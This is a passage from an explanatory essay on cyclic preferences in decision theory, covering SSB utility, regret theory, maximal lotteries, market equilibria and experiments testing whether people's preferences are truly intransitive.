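- sure against long shot: (2 − 2ᵏ)/3
- long shot against likely: (4 + 4ᵏ − 4 × 2ᵏ)/9 = (2ᵏ − 2)²/9.

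All three scores are positive when k is below 1, so any investor who gives large differences less than proportional weight has cyclic preferences here. At k = 1 she is indifferent among the portfolios. When k is above 1, the first two scores are negative and the third is positive, so she ranks the long shot first, the sure portfolio second and the likely one last.

### Regret

In 1982 David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in a separate paper, reached a similar function by thinking about emotions. A person who chooses f over g and then learns what happened may rejoice if f paid more and feel regret if g would have paid more. Regret theory assumes that she takes these feelings into account in advance. If π(s) is the probability of state s, she prefers f to g when

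the sum of π(s) × φ(f(s), g(s)) over all states s

is positive. Here φ combines the value of the prizes with the feelings they cause, and it is again skew-symmetric.

Fishburn illustrates this with two tickets whose prizes depend on one roll of a fair die. The table adds a third ticket, h, made by moving every prize in g one face to the right.

| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
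| f | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 | $500 |
| g | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 | $1,000 |
| h | $1,000 | $500 | $600 | $700 | $800 | $900 |

Some people prefer f to g because f pays $100 more on five of the six faces. Others prefer g because they dread rolling a six and missing $500. Suppose someone's φ is proportional to the square of the difference between prizes, so that $100 counts as 1 and $500 as 25. She prefers g to f because 25 is more than 5 × 1. For the same reason, she prefers h to g, and each later ticket in the series to the one before it. After six such moves she is back at f, so her preferences form a cycle of six tickets.

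She would pay up to $85 for each swap. If she pays $85 to move from f to g, she gains $415 on one face and loses $185 on each of the other five. She still prefers to swap, because 4.15² = 17.2 is slightly more than 5 × 1.85² = 17.1. The six swaps in one cycle could therefore cost her $510.

All the tickets give the same chance of each prize. If a separate die decided each ticket, she would be indifferent among them, because skew symmetry makes φ(p, p) zero. Brandl and Brandt note that SSB utility and regret theory coincide for independent gambles. The two theories can differ when the same event decides both gambles.

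This difference matters in the earlier problem of the man who must choose between two gambles on a single draw. The first gives him three, five or one eggs, and the second gives him one, three or five in the same three cases. He prefers the first gamble's prize in every case, but both gambles give the same chance of each prize. Under regret theory, the first gamble scores (1 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2, so he prefers it, which preserves the principle that a gamble with a better prize in every case is better. SSB utility instead preserves the principle that only the chances matter, so the score is zero and he is indifferent.

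Regret theory also rests on axioms. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives the theory's formula from Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, with the ordering axiom weakened and a dominance condition added. The formula still uses ordinary probabilities, which the agent's preferences determine.

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *A note on Wakker's Cardinal Coordinate Independence*, studied a more general model, which compares two acts state by state and combines the results with any increasing function that treats the two acts symmetrically. Apart from a technical condition, the model requires only that the agent can compare any two acts and that her comparisons of differences between outcomes do not contradict one another from state to state. The model does not assume transitivity, but she still prefers an act that is at least as good in every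 state and better in one, and ignores states in which two acts have the same outcome. However, an observer may no longer be able to tell which event she thinks is more likely. For example, she may prefer to bet on rain rather than snow when the prize is money, but on snow rather than rain when the prize is a holiday.

### Choosing by lottery

The man with the eggs has no best option among one, three and five eggs. Baumann suggested that someone in this position could leave the choice to a suitable lottery, and SSB utility makes it possible to calculate which one. Give the three options labels: a for three eggs, b for one egg and c for five. Then φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 2 and φ(c, a) = 3. Let p be the lottery that gives a, b and c with probabilities 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. Its scores against the three options are

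- φ(p, a) = 3/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 = 0
- φ(p, b) = 2/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = 0
- φ(p, c) = 2/6 × (−3) + 3/6 × 2 = 0.

The score of p against any other lottery over the three options is a weighted average of these zeros, so it is also zero. He prefers no other lottery to p, so p is a maximal lottery. It is the only one here because, given any other lottery, he would prefer at least one of the options.

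In a cycle of three, the probability of each option is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If the man came to prefer three eggs to one twice as strongly, so that φ(a, b) rose to 2, the probabilities of three, one and five eggs would become 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Three eggs would become less likely, even though his preference for them over one had grown. This is because the lottery has to balance every comparison at once, which requires a higher chance of five eggs.

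A maximal lottery exists for any finite number of options, because of the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. The proof uses a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x, y) dollars, or is paid if this is negative. The theorem implies that this game has a value v such that the first player can choose a lottery that guarantees her at least v on average, and the second can choose one that keeps her average to at most v. Skew symmetry puts the players in the same position, so v is zero. The first player therefore has a lottery p with φ(p, y) of at least zero for every y, which means that no option is preferred to p.

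Calling p the best choice may suggest too much, since the man is indifferent between p and each of one, three and five eggs. Under expected utility, an agent never needs a lottery to find a best choice, because every option that a maximal lottery might select is itself a best choice.

With cyclic preferences, the lottery is satisfactory only until it is drawn, because whichever number of eggs the man gets, he would prefer another. Drawing again does not help, because he is indifferent between the lottery and what he has just won, and he would also prefer another number to the next result. He needs either a rule that makes the draw final or the resolve to stick to it.

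Brandl and Brandt claim that the lottery protects such an agent from money pumps. They argue that if every mixture were available, he could pick his favourite and would not be tempted to exchange it. That is true until the draw, but a maximal lottery does not protect him from Gustafsson's dealer, who waits for the result before offering a swap.

The difficulty disappears when the agent can divide something instead of drawing lots. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates consider four ways to divide a national budget. Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. If these margins are taken as values of φ, the best mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C, which ties with each of those three proposals and beats D. The delegates can carry out this mixture without drawing lots, and so without a result to regret, by spending 25% on education, 26.7%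 on transport, 30% on health and 18.3% on the military.

Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that applying the theory to budgets requires a strong assumption. A delegate's preferences must be linear in the mixture, so spending on one department cannot have diminishing returns or make spending on another more useful. Under this kind of assumption, they also prove a positive counterpart to Arrow's theorem. If the group's preference is allowed to be cyclic and delegates prefer whichever mixture is more likely to yield the proposal they like better, adding up their SSB functions is the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats everyone alike.

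### Markets without transitivity

In 1971 Hugo Sonnenschein proved that an agent can have a best option without transitive preferences and without any formula for φ. He assumed that the available options form a closed, bounded and convex set, so any blend of two of them is also available. He needed only two assumptions about preferences. The options preferred to any given x must form a convex set, and the options worse than any given y must form an open set, meaning that if y is better than x, it is also better than everything close enough to x.

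A short proof by contradiction shows what each assumption contributes. Suppose the agent has no best option, so for every x there is some y that she prefers. By openness, she also prefers that y to everything near x. Because the set of options is closed and bounded, we can choose finitely many of these ys so that every option is beaten by at least one of them. We can then match each x with a blend of the chosen ys that beat it, using weights that vary continuously with x. By convexity, she prefers the blend to x. But Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this continuous rule maps some x to itself, so she would prefer that x to itself, which is impossible.

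The argument requires neither transitivity nor acyclicity. Someone might prefer a whole evening of swimming to one of reading with strength 1, reading to cooking with strength 2, and cooking to swimming with strength 3. She can still have a best way to divide six hours among the three. If the SSB formula applies to hours as it does to probabilities, the best division is two hours of swimming, three of reading and one of cooking.

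The egg buyer who avoids thirteen has transitive preferences, but they are not convex, because thirteen lies between two counts she likes better. She can still choose from a finite menu by taking the option with the highest utility. The dip in her utility at thirteen causes problems when prices have to make supply equal demand.

Suppose there are thirteen eggs for sale and she is the only buyer. A competitive equilibrium would need a price at which she wants exactly thirteen. As shown earlier, no such price exists, so there is no equilibrium. Selling fractions of an egg would not help if her utility fell in a straight line from twelve eggs to thirteen and rose in a straight line from thirteen to fourteen.

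If there are 26 eggs, a second buyer with the same preferences solves the problem, because one buyer can take twelve and the other fourteen. At a dollar each, either buyer values any number of eggs except thirteen at exactly what they cost. The dip is therefore most troublesome in markets with few buyers, where one person's refusal to hold thirteen leaves eggs unsold.

Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1974 that a market equilibrium can exist even when consumers' preferences are neither complete nor transitive. Wayne Shafer and Sonnenschein extended the approach in 1975 to more general economies, in which an agent's options and preferences may depend on what others do. These results still assume continuity and convexity. Convexity rules out demand that jumps over an amount, as the egg buyer's jumps over thirteen. Mas-Colell's theorem also assumes that consumers are not satiated, which rules out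 some preferences that Sonnenschein's theorem allows.

Not every cyclic preference is convex. The man who takes the smaller carton when the difference is four prefers both four and six eggs to one, but does not prefer five to one. This violates convexity, as does the dip at thirteen. Neither example is a problem when the options are gambles, because an even mixture of twelve and fourteen eggs is then a coin toss that never yields thirteen. Expected utility and SSB utility both guarantee convexity over gambles, whatever the preferences over counts.

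### Sharing objects by lottery

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) applies these ideas to the problem of assigning objects to an equal number of people, one each. A fair procedure usually has to involve chance, since two people may want the same object. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving everyone the same budget of artificial money to buy chances of getting each object. Prices adjust until people's chances of getting each object add up to one.

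For people who maximise expected utility, Hylland and Zeckhauser's market has an equilibrium in which nobody prefers another person's lottery to her own, so the assignment is envy-free. If people who are indifferent among affordable lotteries take the cheapest, the assignment is also efficient, meaning that no other assignment is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

Becker and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists when preferences are only continuous and convex. The equilibrium assignment is envy-free because everyone has the same budget and could have bought anyone else's lottery. It is also weakly efficient, meaning that no other assignment is better for everyone. If another assignment were, each person's lottery in it would cost more than her budget, so the total cost would exceed the total budget. This is impossible because both assignments contain the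 same objects and therefore cost the same in total at the equilibrium prices.

An equilibrium is not always fully efficient. In the paper's example, two people prefer a to b to c. A third prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c, so her preferences are intransitive without forming a strict cycle. Every strict preference has a strength of 1. Each person has a budget of 1/3, and the equilibrium prices are 5/9 for a, 2/9 for b and 0 for c.

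| Assignment | First two people, each | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | a 1/2, b 1/4, c 1/4 | b 1/2, c 1/2 |
| Alternative | a 1/2, b 1/2 | c for certain |

The first two people prefer the alternative because it replaces their chance of c with a greater chance of b. The third is indifferent between the two assignments, so the alternative is better overall. But it makes the third person envious, because she prefers an even chance of a or b to the certainty of c. Becker and colleagues prove that, with these preferences, no assignment is both efficient and envy-free.

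The problem comes from the third person's equilibrium lottery. Her half chance of b and half chance of c cancel out when compared with a, and she has no preference between b and c, so she is indifferent between this lottery and every other one. The man's maximal lottery over one, three and five eggs has the same feature. An agent prefers no alternative to such a lottery but will exchange it for almost any of them, so prices no longer allocate objects to the people who want them most.

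Becker and colleagues restore both properties for SSB preferences by requiring that a person strictly prefer each of her best lotteries to every lottery that is not one of them. This condition holds whenever her preferences among the objects themselves are transitive, even if her preferences among lotteries form a cycle. Without the condition, for any positive limit on envy, however small, there is an efficient assignment in which nobody's envy exceeds that limit.

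The results are also relevant to methods that ask people only to rank the objects. Under the probabilistic serial rule, everyone acquires chances of her favourite remaining object at the same speed until it runs out. Becker and colleagues report simulations of this rule by Morawski in which people prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them a better object. Another assignment would have been better for everyone in more than a quarter of cases with four people and in over 90% with seven. Becker and colleagues' version of Hylland and Zeckhauser's market avoids this inefficiency and is still envy-free.

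### One-way scores and sets of scores

An analyst may not need a function of two options if the preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle. A Richter-Peleg function, the one-way score that Gorno and Monteiro study, may be enough, although it can rank options that the agent does not compare.

Suppose a person prefers a slightly better apple to an apple but cannot compare either with an orange. Scores of 1 for the apple, 2 for the better apple and 1.5 for the orange are acceptable because the better apple scores higher than the apple. The orange also scores higher than the apple, though she does not prefer it, so nobody could recover her preferences from the scores. The scores are still useful for choosing, because she never prefers another option to the one with the highest score.

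If she chose by the scores above, she would always take the better apple and never the orange, although she has no reason to reject either. Giving both a score of 2 fixes this. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive but possibly incomplete preference has a Richter-Peleg function, then for any menu there is such a function that gives the top score to exactly the options that nothing on the menu beats. Different menus may require different functions.

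Several utility functions together can represent an incomplete preference without losing information. In this case two are enough. One assigns 1 to the apple, 2 to the better apple and 0 to the orange, and the other assigns them 1, 2 and 3. One option is at least as good as another when its value is at least as high in both functions. The better apple therefore beats the apple, but the orange is below both apples in one function and above both in the other, so it is not comparable with either. Preferences defined this way are always transitive, so no such list of functions can represent a cycle.

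Hiroki Nishimura and Efe Ok showed in 2016 that several sets of utility functions can represent preferences that contain cycles. In their maxmin representation, x is at least as good as y when, in at least one set, every function gives x at least as high a value as y. This can represent the students who chose marriage partners by majority rule, with each partner scored from 1 to 3 on each attribute.

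| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Let the three sets of utility functions be intelligence and looks, intelligence and wealth, and looks and wealth. Partner x beats y because x ranks higher on both intelligence and wealth, and y does not rank higher on both functions in any set. In the same way, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth. The sets reproduce the cycle exactly, using only ordinary utility functions.

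Representations of this kind cover a very wide range of preferences, including incomplete ones, and Nishimura and Ok's theorem does not require gambles. However, they help less with choosing. Under the student's three sets, each partner loses to another, but the sets do not include the strengths of preference needed to calculate a maximal lottery. If she counts every majority as equally strong, φ is 1 for each step of the cycle and the maximal lottery gives each partner a one-third chance. If she cares more about some differences than others, she has to specify φ herself.

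## Telling a real cycle from inconsistent answers

We need a model that allows cycles only if people's preferences really are cyclic, which is hard to establish because people often answer the same question differently on different days. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have cyclic preferences, or she may have made one careless mistake or changed her mind between questions.

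Careless answers can produce many cycles. With three options, someone who tosses a coin for each of the three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. With five options, there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, notes that only 120 of these patterns are transitive, so the coin tosser would violate transitivity 88% of the time.

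### An adviser with three rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two meeting places each time. He offers her each pair of places 30 times. She chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. When he questions her rationality, she explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day.

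| Day | Places from nearest to furthest | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose a person ranks three options A > B > C on a third of days, B > C > A on another third, and C > A > B on the rest. Her preferences are transitive every day, but over many days she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Condorcet's three voters, who each hold one of these rankings, produce the same cycle by majority vote.

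Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if she chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. She chooses A over C only a third of the time. This does not prove that her preferences are cyclic.

The adviser fits a random-preference model, also called a mixture model. Such a person has some probability of holding each possible ranking, and answers every question from the ranking she holds at that moment. Her probability of choosing x over y is then

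P(x, y) = the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that place x above y.

This model still excludes some behaviour. Take the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". Under any ranking, either one or two of them are true, whereas under a cycle all three are true or none is. Averaging over the rankings gives

1 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

Since P(C, A) = 1 − P(A, C), the upper limit is equivalent to the triangle inequality,

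P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she satisfies the inequality with nothing to spare.

Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another adviser, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can explain them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If he ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, he must do both at least 80% of the time. He would then choose A over C at least 80% of the time, but he does so only 70% of the time.

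### What the two tests can rule out

If a person has one fixed ranking and makes mistakes less than half the time on each question, her majority choices will match her ranking, so they will satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. A violation therefore rules out this kind of person, but it could still come from a mixture of rankings. A violation of the triangle inequality rules out any mixture of rankings without mistakes, though mistakes could also cause the violation.

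*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives an example that reproduces the second adviser's percentages. Suppose someone always ranks A above B and B above C, but errs in 10% of her choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. She will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. These percentages violate the triangle inequality even though she has a single transitive ranking.

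Both tests can also miss real cycles. In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person has cyclic preferences a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out, so the choice proportions pass both tests.

| True preferences | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(C, A) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
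| Three rankings, a third each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Fails | Holds |
| Always A, B, C, with errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Holds | Fails |
| Two opposite cycles and one ranking | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Holds | Holds |
| Always the same cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails |

Failing both tests is harder to explain away. Suppose the error rate on each question is below one half and doesn't depend on what the person truly prefers. Errors then pull every proportion towards one half. If the three proportions round the circle are all above one half and add up to more than 2, the error-free proportions must also add up to more than 2, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Under this assumption, some of the true preferences must be cyclic.

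### Tversky's eight students

Tversky's 1969 experiment used the five gambles described earlier, in which the chance of winning rises as the payoff falls. He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. He counted x as preferred to y if a student chose x more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity.

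Tversky concluded that some of the students had cyclic preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one student's violation was significant under the correct one. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's article in the previous 20 years, but fewer than 25 of this correction.

The students also had to choose one gamble in every pair, even if they thought the two were equally good. An indifferent student will choose each about half the time, and small chance variations can easily turn her majority choices into a cycle.

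Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data with a mixture model that allows all 120 strict rankings of the five gambles but no errors. For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits this model if and only if it satisfies every triangle inequality. Five options give 20 of these inequalities. Six of the eight students violated at least one, but the violations were statistically significant for only one student.

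The number of violations is a poor guide to their importance. One student violated six of the inequalities, but by so little that chance would produce a result at least as extreme 34% of the time. For another student, who violated only one, that figure was 20%.

A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not include mixture models among the alternatives.

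They also ran a new experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected. One set of gambles had Tversky's probabilities with payoffs adjusted for inflation, another had equal expected values, and a third offered gift certificates. Each student chose between every pair in each set 20 times. With Tversky's gambles, four students' choice proportions violated the triangle inequalities, one of them significantly. With the equal-value gambles, eight students' proportions did, again one of them significantly. The gift certificates produced no significant violations.

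At a 5% significance level, 54 sets of data should produce two or three significant violations by chance, and there were two. However, both came from the same student, which would be a surprising coincidence if they were false alarms, so that student may be a real exception.

The triangle inequalities are restrictive enough for this fit to count as evidence for the mixture model. Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the model and simulated an experiment with each. None of the simulated results satisfied all the inequalities, and the test would have rejected the model for 77% of the sets. By contrast, 14 of the 18 real students satisfied all the inequalities with Tversky's gambles.

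### Asking every question twice

The mixture model attributes all inconsistency to changing preferences. Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model also allows for mistakes, and estimates how common they are from repeated questions. It assumes a person's preferences stay the same within a short session, so if she gives two different answers to the same question in that session, one must be a mistake.

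If her error rate on a question is e and her errors are independent, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she prefers. If people's answers differ 32% of the time, e is therefore 0.2. The analyst can then work out p, the proportion of people who truly prefer A to B, from how many choose A both times:

P(A twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

Suppose each person mistakenly chooses the option they don't prefer 20% of the time, independently on each choice, and let p be the share of people who truly prefer A to B. If 34% of people choose A twice, p is one half. If only 4% do, p is zero, because people who prefer B would make two mistakes in a row that often (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

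Three questions comparing A, B and C in pairs allow eight possible patterns of true preference, two of them cycles. Suppose the error rate on every question is 10%. A person who ranks A, B, C will show the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of rounds, but will show it two rounds in a row only 0.7% of the time. A person whose preferences really form that cycle will show it in 73% of rounds, and two rounds in a row 53% of the time. A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than a single one.

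*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) applied this method to Tversky's gambles with far larger samples. The table gives the results for the first, third and fifth gambles. The predicted cycle would arise if people chose the gamble with the higher payoff unless the chances of winning differed enough.

| Participants | Number | Repeated the predicted cycle | Repeated the opposite cycle | Estimated share with true cycles |
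|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, original prizes | 417 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Students, prizes 100 times as large | 327 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Students, chances shown as pie charts | 321 | 6 | 2 | 4% |

Most people's choices were transitive. In the first group, 220 of the 417 students gave the same ranking both times, ordering the three gambles by their chance of winning. An improved model that allowed some students to make more mistakes than others lowered the estimate for this group from 5% to 3%.

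Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspected that Tversky had found more cycles because he showed the chances of winning only as pie charts. To test this, they gave half of the 321 students charts with percentages and half charts without, and did the same with 340 people recruited online. They estimated that 5.8% of the people who saw no percentages had cyclic preferences, both among the students and in the online group. Among those who saw percentages, the estimates were 1.8% for the students and 1.1% for the online group.

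They attribute the extra cycles to a visual illusion. People may see two similar slices as equal, then weigh chances against payoffs as usual. An extra pair of questions supports this over the rule Tversky proposed, in which people compare one feature at a time. Both questions offered a choice between a riskier gamble, which paid $7.25 or $1.25, and a safer one, which paid $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had a 5% chance of their higher prize in one question and a 95% chance in the other. Someone who compares one feature at a time would ignore these chances, which are the same for both gambles, and make the same choice in both questions.

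But 190 of the 321 students chose the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95% both times they were asked. Of the 37 whose choices looked cyclic by Tversky's more lenient standard, 26 did the same.

### Whether choice proportions are enough

Birnbaum objects that Regenwetter and colleagues use only the proportion of times a person chooses each option in a pair, and ignore which answers she gives in the same session. Suppose one person holds the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. Another prefers A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and has the reverse cycle the other half. Both choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, so no test based on proportions can tell them apart, even though their patterns of answers within a session would be completely different.

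The significance test for the mixture model also assumes that each answer is drawn independently from fixed probabilities. Suppose a person chooses between A and B twice in each session. She prefers A in half her sessions and B in the rest, and she answers against her preference 10% of the time. She chooses A half the time overall, so independence implies that she will choose it both times in 25% of sessions. She will actually do so in 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%.

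*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) reports three experiments with 136 participants. In the first, 51 students answered each question up to 40 times over two sessions a week apart. Most participants across the three experiments violated independence, and many seemed to change their preferences during the study, but very few showed systematic cycles. The scarcity of cycles agrees with the results of Regenwetter and colleagues, whose method Birnbaum and Bahra reject.

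Regenwetter and colleagues can reply that they separated repeated questions with other gambles to make the answers more nearly independent, and they acknowledged that their test depends on independence. Their simple model, which allows only rankings and no errors, also fits almost all the data, so they see no need for a more permissive one until it explains something theirs cannot. Guo, who wrote her dissertation under Regenwetter, adds that counting cyclic patterns does not show how badly a transitive model fits.

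Guo's criticism applies to simple counts of cycles, but less to the true-and-error model, which estimates how many cycles come from mistakes. Regenwetter and several co-authors raised another objection in 2013, that true-and-error models either assume independent answers or cannot be tested. Birnbaum rejects this, and the data can indeed contradict the model, because asking three questions twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers and the model has only ten free parameters to fit their frequencies. One weakness of the model is that it needs preferences to stay fixed while people answer each question twice.

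Guo's results support transitivity less than those of Regenwetter and colleagues. She compared transitive and intransitive theories on data from several experiments, using both mixture models and models with errors. People differed widely in which theory fitted them best, and the intransitive rules fitted reasonably well. These fits don't show how many people had cyclic preferences, because a rule such as Tversky's also produces ordinary rankings if the threshold is small or large enough.

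### Gambles designed to produce cycles

All these experiments might have found few cycles because they used the wrong gambles. Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three gambles, based on the dice-like paradox in which each option usually beats the next. In their fourth set, each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

X = (£15, £15, £3), Y = (£10, £10, £10) and Z = (£27, £5, £5).

The chances of winning are the same as for the broker's three portfolios, so someone who always picks the option more likely to win will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

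A hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between every pair of gambles twice, and ranked the three gambles in each set between the two rounds of choices. Each student played one randomly selected choice for real money. Outside one control set, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles. Butler and Pogrebna compare this with a benchmark of 5%, but choosing by coin toss would have produced 25%.

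The repeated patterns are better evidence. Students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these patterns, or 32%, were cycles. If they had answered by tossing a coin, they would have repeated a pattern in only about 125 cases. The more consistent half of the students also averaged more cycles than the less consistent half (6.2 against 4.6 out of a possible 20), which is the opposite of what one would expect if the cycles came mainly from carelessness.

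Butler and Pogrebna also used choices among all three gambles to test the mixture model. Under that model, anyone who puts Y first among the three must rank it above Z, so the proportion who put Y first cannot exceed the proportion who choose Y over Z. In the fourth set, 35.5% chose Y over Z when they saw only those two, but 48.5% put Y first among the three. This rules out a mixture of rankings that stays the same however many gambles are on offer. It does not by itself show that preferences are cyclic, because people may value a sure £10 differently when they also see X.

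Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets. All three ran opposite to the predicted direction, with people preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z.

| Set | X | Y | Z | Students who repeated this cycle | Estimated share who truly had it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £15, £15, £3 | £10 for certain | £27, £5, £5 | 26 | 51% (40–62%) |
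| 7 | £9, £9, £3 | £6 for certain | £16, £4, £4 | 12 | 34% (19–52%) |
| 10 | £14, £14, £2 | £8 for certain | £21, £6, £6 | 17 | 38% (24–59%) |

The best evidence for the predicted cycle came from set 3, where seven students repeated it. They are unlikely to have been following the probable-winner rule, which should have given them the same cycle in sets 4, 7 and 10, where no student repeated it. Regret theory can produce the opposite cycle, but only if people compared the prizes position by position on the screen, as if one draw decided both gambles.

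In eight of the 11 sets, Birnbaum rejected the hypothesis that everyone's preferences were transitive. However, the true-and-error model did not fit the fourth set, which appeared to have the most cycles. In the second round, 33 students switched away from the cycle and only 13 switched to it, but these numbers should have been about equal if preferences had stayed the same. Ranking the gambles between the rounds may have encouraged transitive answers. The model also assigns a 37% share to the predicted cycle in this set, although nobody repeated it.

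The first round gives evidence of cycles in this set even if preferences changed. In Birnbaum's table, 77% of students chose Y over X, 75% chose Z over Y, and 85% chose X over Z. These proportions add up to 2.37, more than four standard errors above the limit of 2. By the earlier argument, no mixture of rankings could produce them, even with mistakes, as long as the error rate on each question is below one half and the same for everyone. In the second round, after the ranking task, the total was 1.75, which is within the limit.

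### How common true cycles are

Estimates of how common true cycles are depend heavily on the gambles. With Tversky's gambles, 1% to 6% of people appear to have true cycles. Across Butler and Pogrebna's 11 sets, Birnbaum estimates that an average of 11% of preference patterns follow the predicted cycle and 18% follow the opposite one. The 11% is much less certain, because most of it comes from three sets whose confidence intervals extend to zero. Neither experiment shows how common cycles are in everyday choices, because the researchers chose gambles they expected to produce cycles.

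An average of 18% could mean that a few people nearly always have cyclic preferences or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum ran a 2021 experiment with gambles of Butler and Pogrebna's design, asking 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, while most people's answers were consistent with transitivity.

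Fourteen people appeared to change their true preferences during the study. For 21 of the 22 people, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, as expected if preferences drift gradually. Changing preferences are therefore common, as Regenwetter and colleagues supposed, but they do not explain all the cycles.

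## Estimating preferences from cyclic comparison data

If some people's preferences really are cyclic, an analyst who gives each option a single score will keep mispredicting their choices, however much data she collects. The standard model for comparison data, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, does give each option a single score. It has the same form as the logit model for cartons of eggs:

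P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

Here r(i) is the score of option i. "Beats" can mean that a person chooses i over j or that team i defeats team j. Much of the work on cycles in such data comes from sport, where the same pairs meet repeatedly.

### What one score per option can express

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds that i beats j are r(i) − r(j), so they add up to zero around any loop:

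(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The model can fit a dip at thirteen because each count of eggs can have its own score. For the buyer who avoids thirteen, the log odds are 1.5 for twelve over thirteen, −3.5 for thirteen over fourteen and 2 for fourteen over twelve, which sum to zero.

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The odds in each pair are two to one, so the log odds are ln 2, or about 0.69, and they add up to about 2.08 around the loop. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If each pair is compared equally often, every option wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts a win probability of one half in every pair.

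The model also excludes some patterns without cycles. If A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C two thirds of the time, the odds multiply to four to one, so A has to beat C 80% of the time. Someone who chose A over C 70% of the time would not fit, even though her majority choices are transitive.

When some pairs play more often than others, the model's predictions can be worse than coin tossing. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) considers three players, one who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. If rock plays scissors more often than the other pairs play, the model ranks rock first. For example, with 20 games between rock and scissors and 10 for each of the other two pairs, the fitted model gives rock a 60% chance of beating paper, although rock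 always loses to paper.

### Separating the scores from the circular part

An analyst can measure how much a single scale leaves out. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, borrow a method from geometry that splits a set of comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that runs in circles. Let Y(i, j) be the margin by which i beats j, so that Y(j, i) = −Y(i, j). The margin could be the log odds, the difference between two percentages or an average difference in ratings. The analyst then finds the scores s that minimise

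the sum of (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))² over all pairs,

giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Whatever the scores can't reproduce is the circular part.

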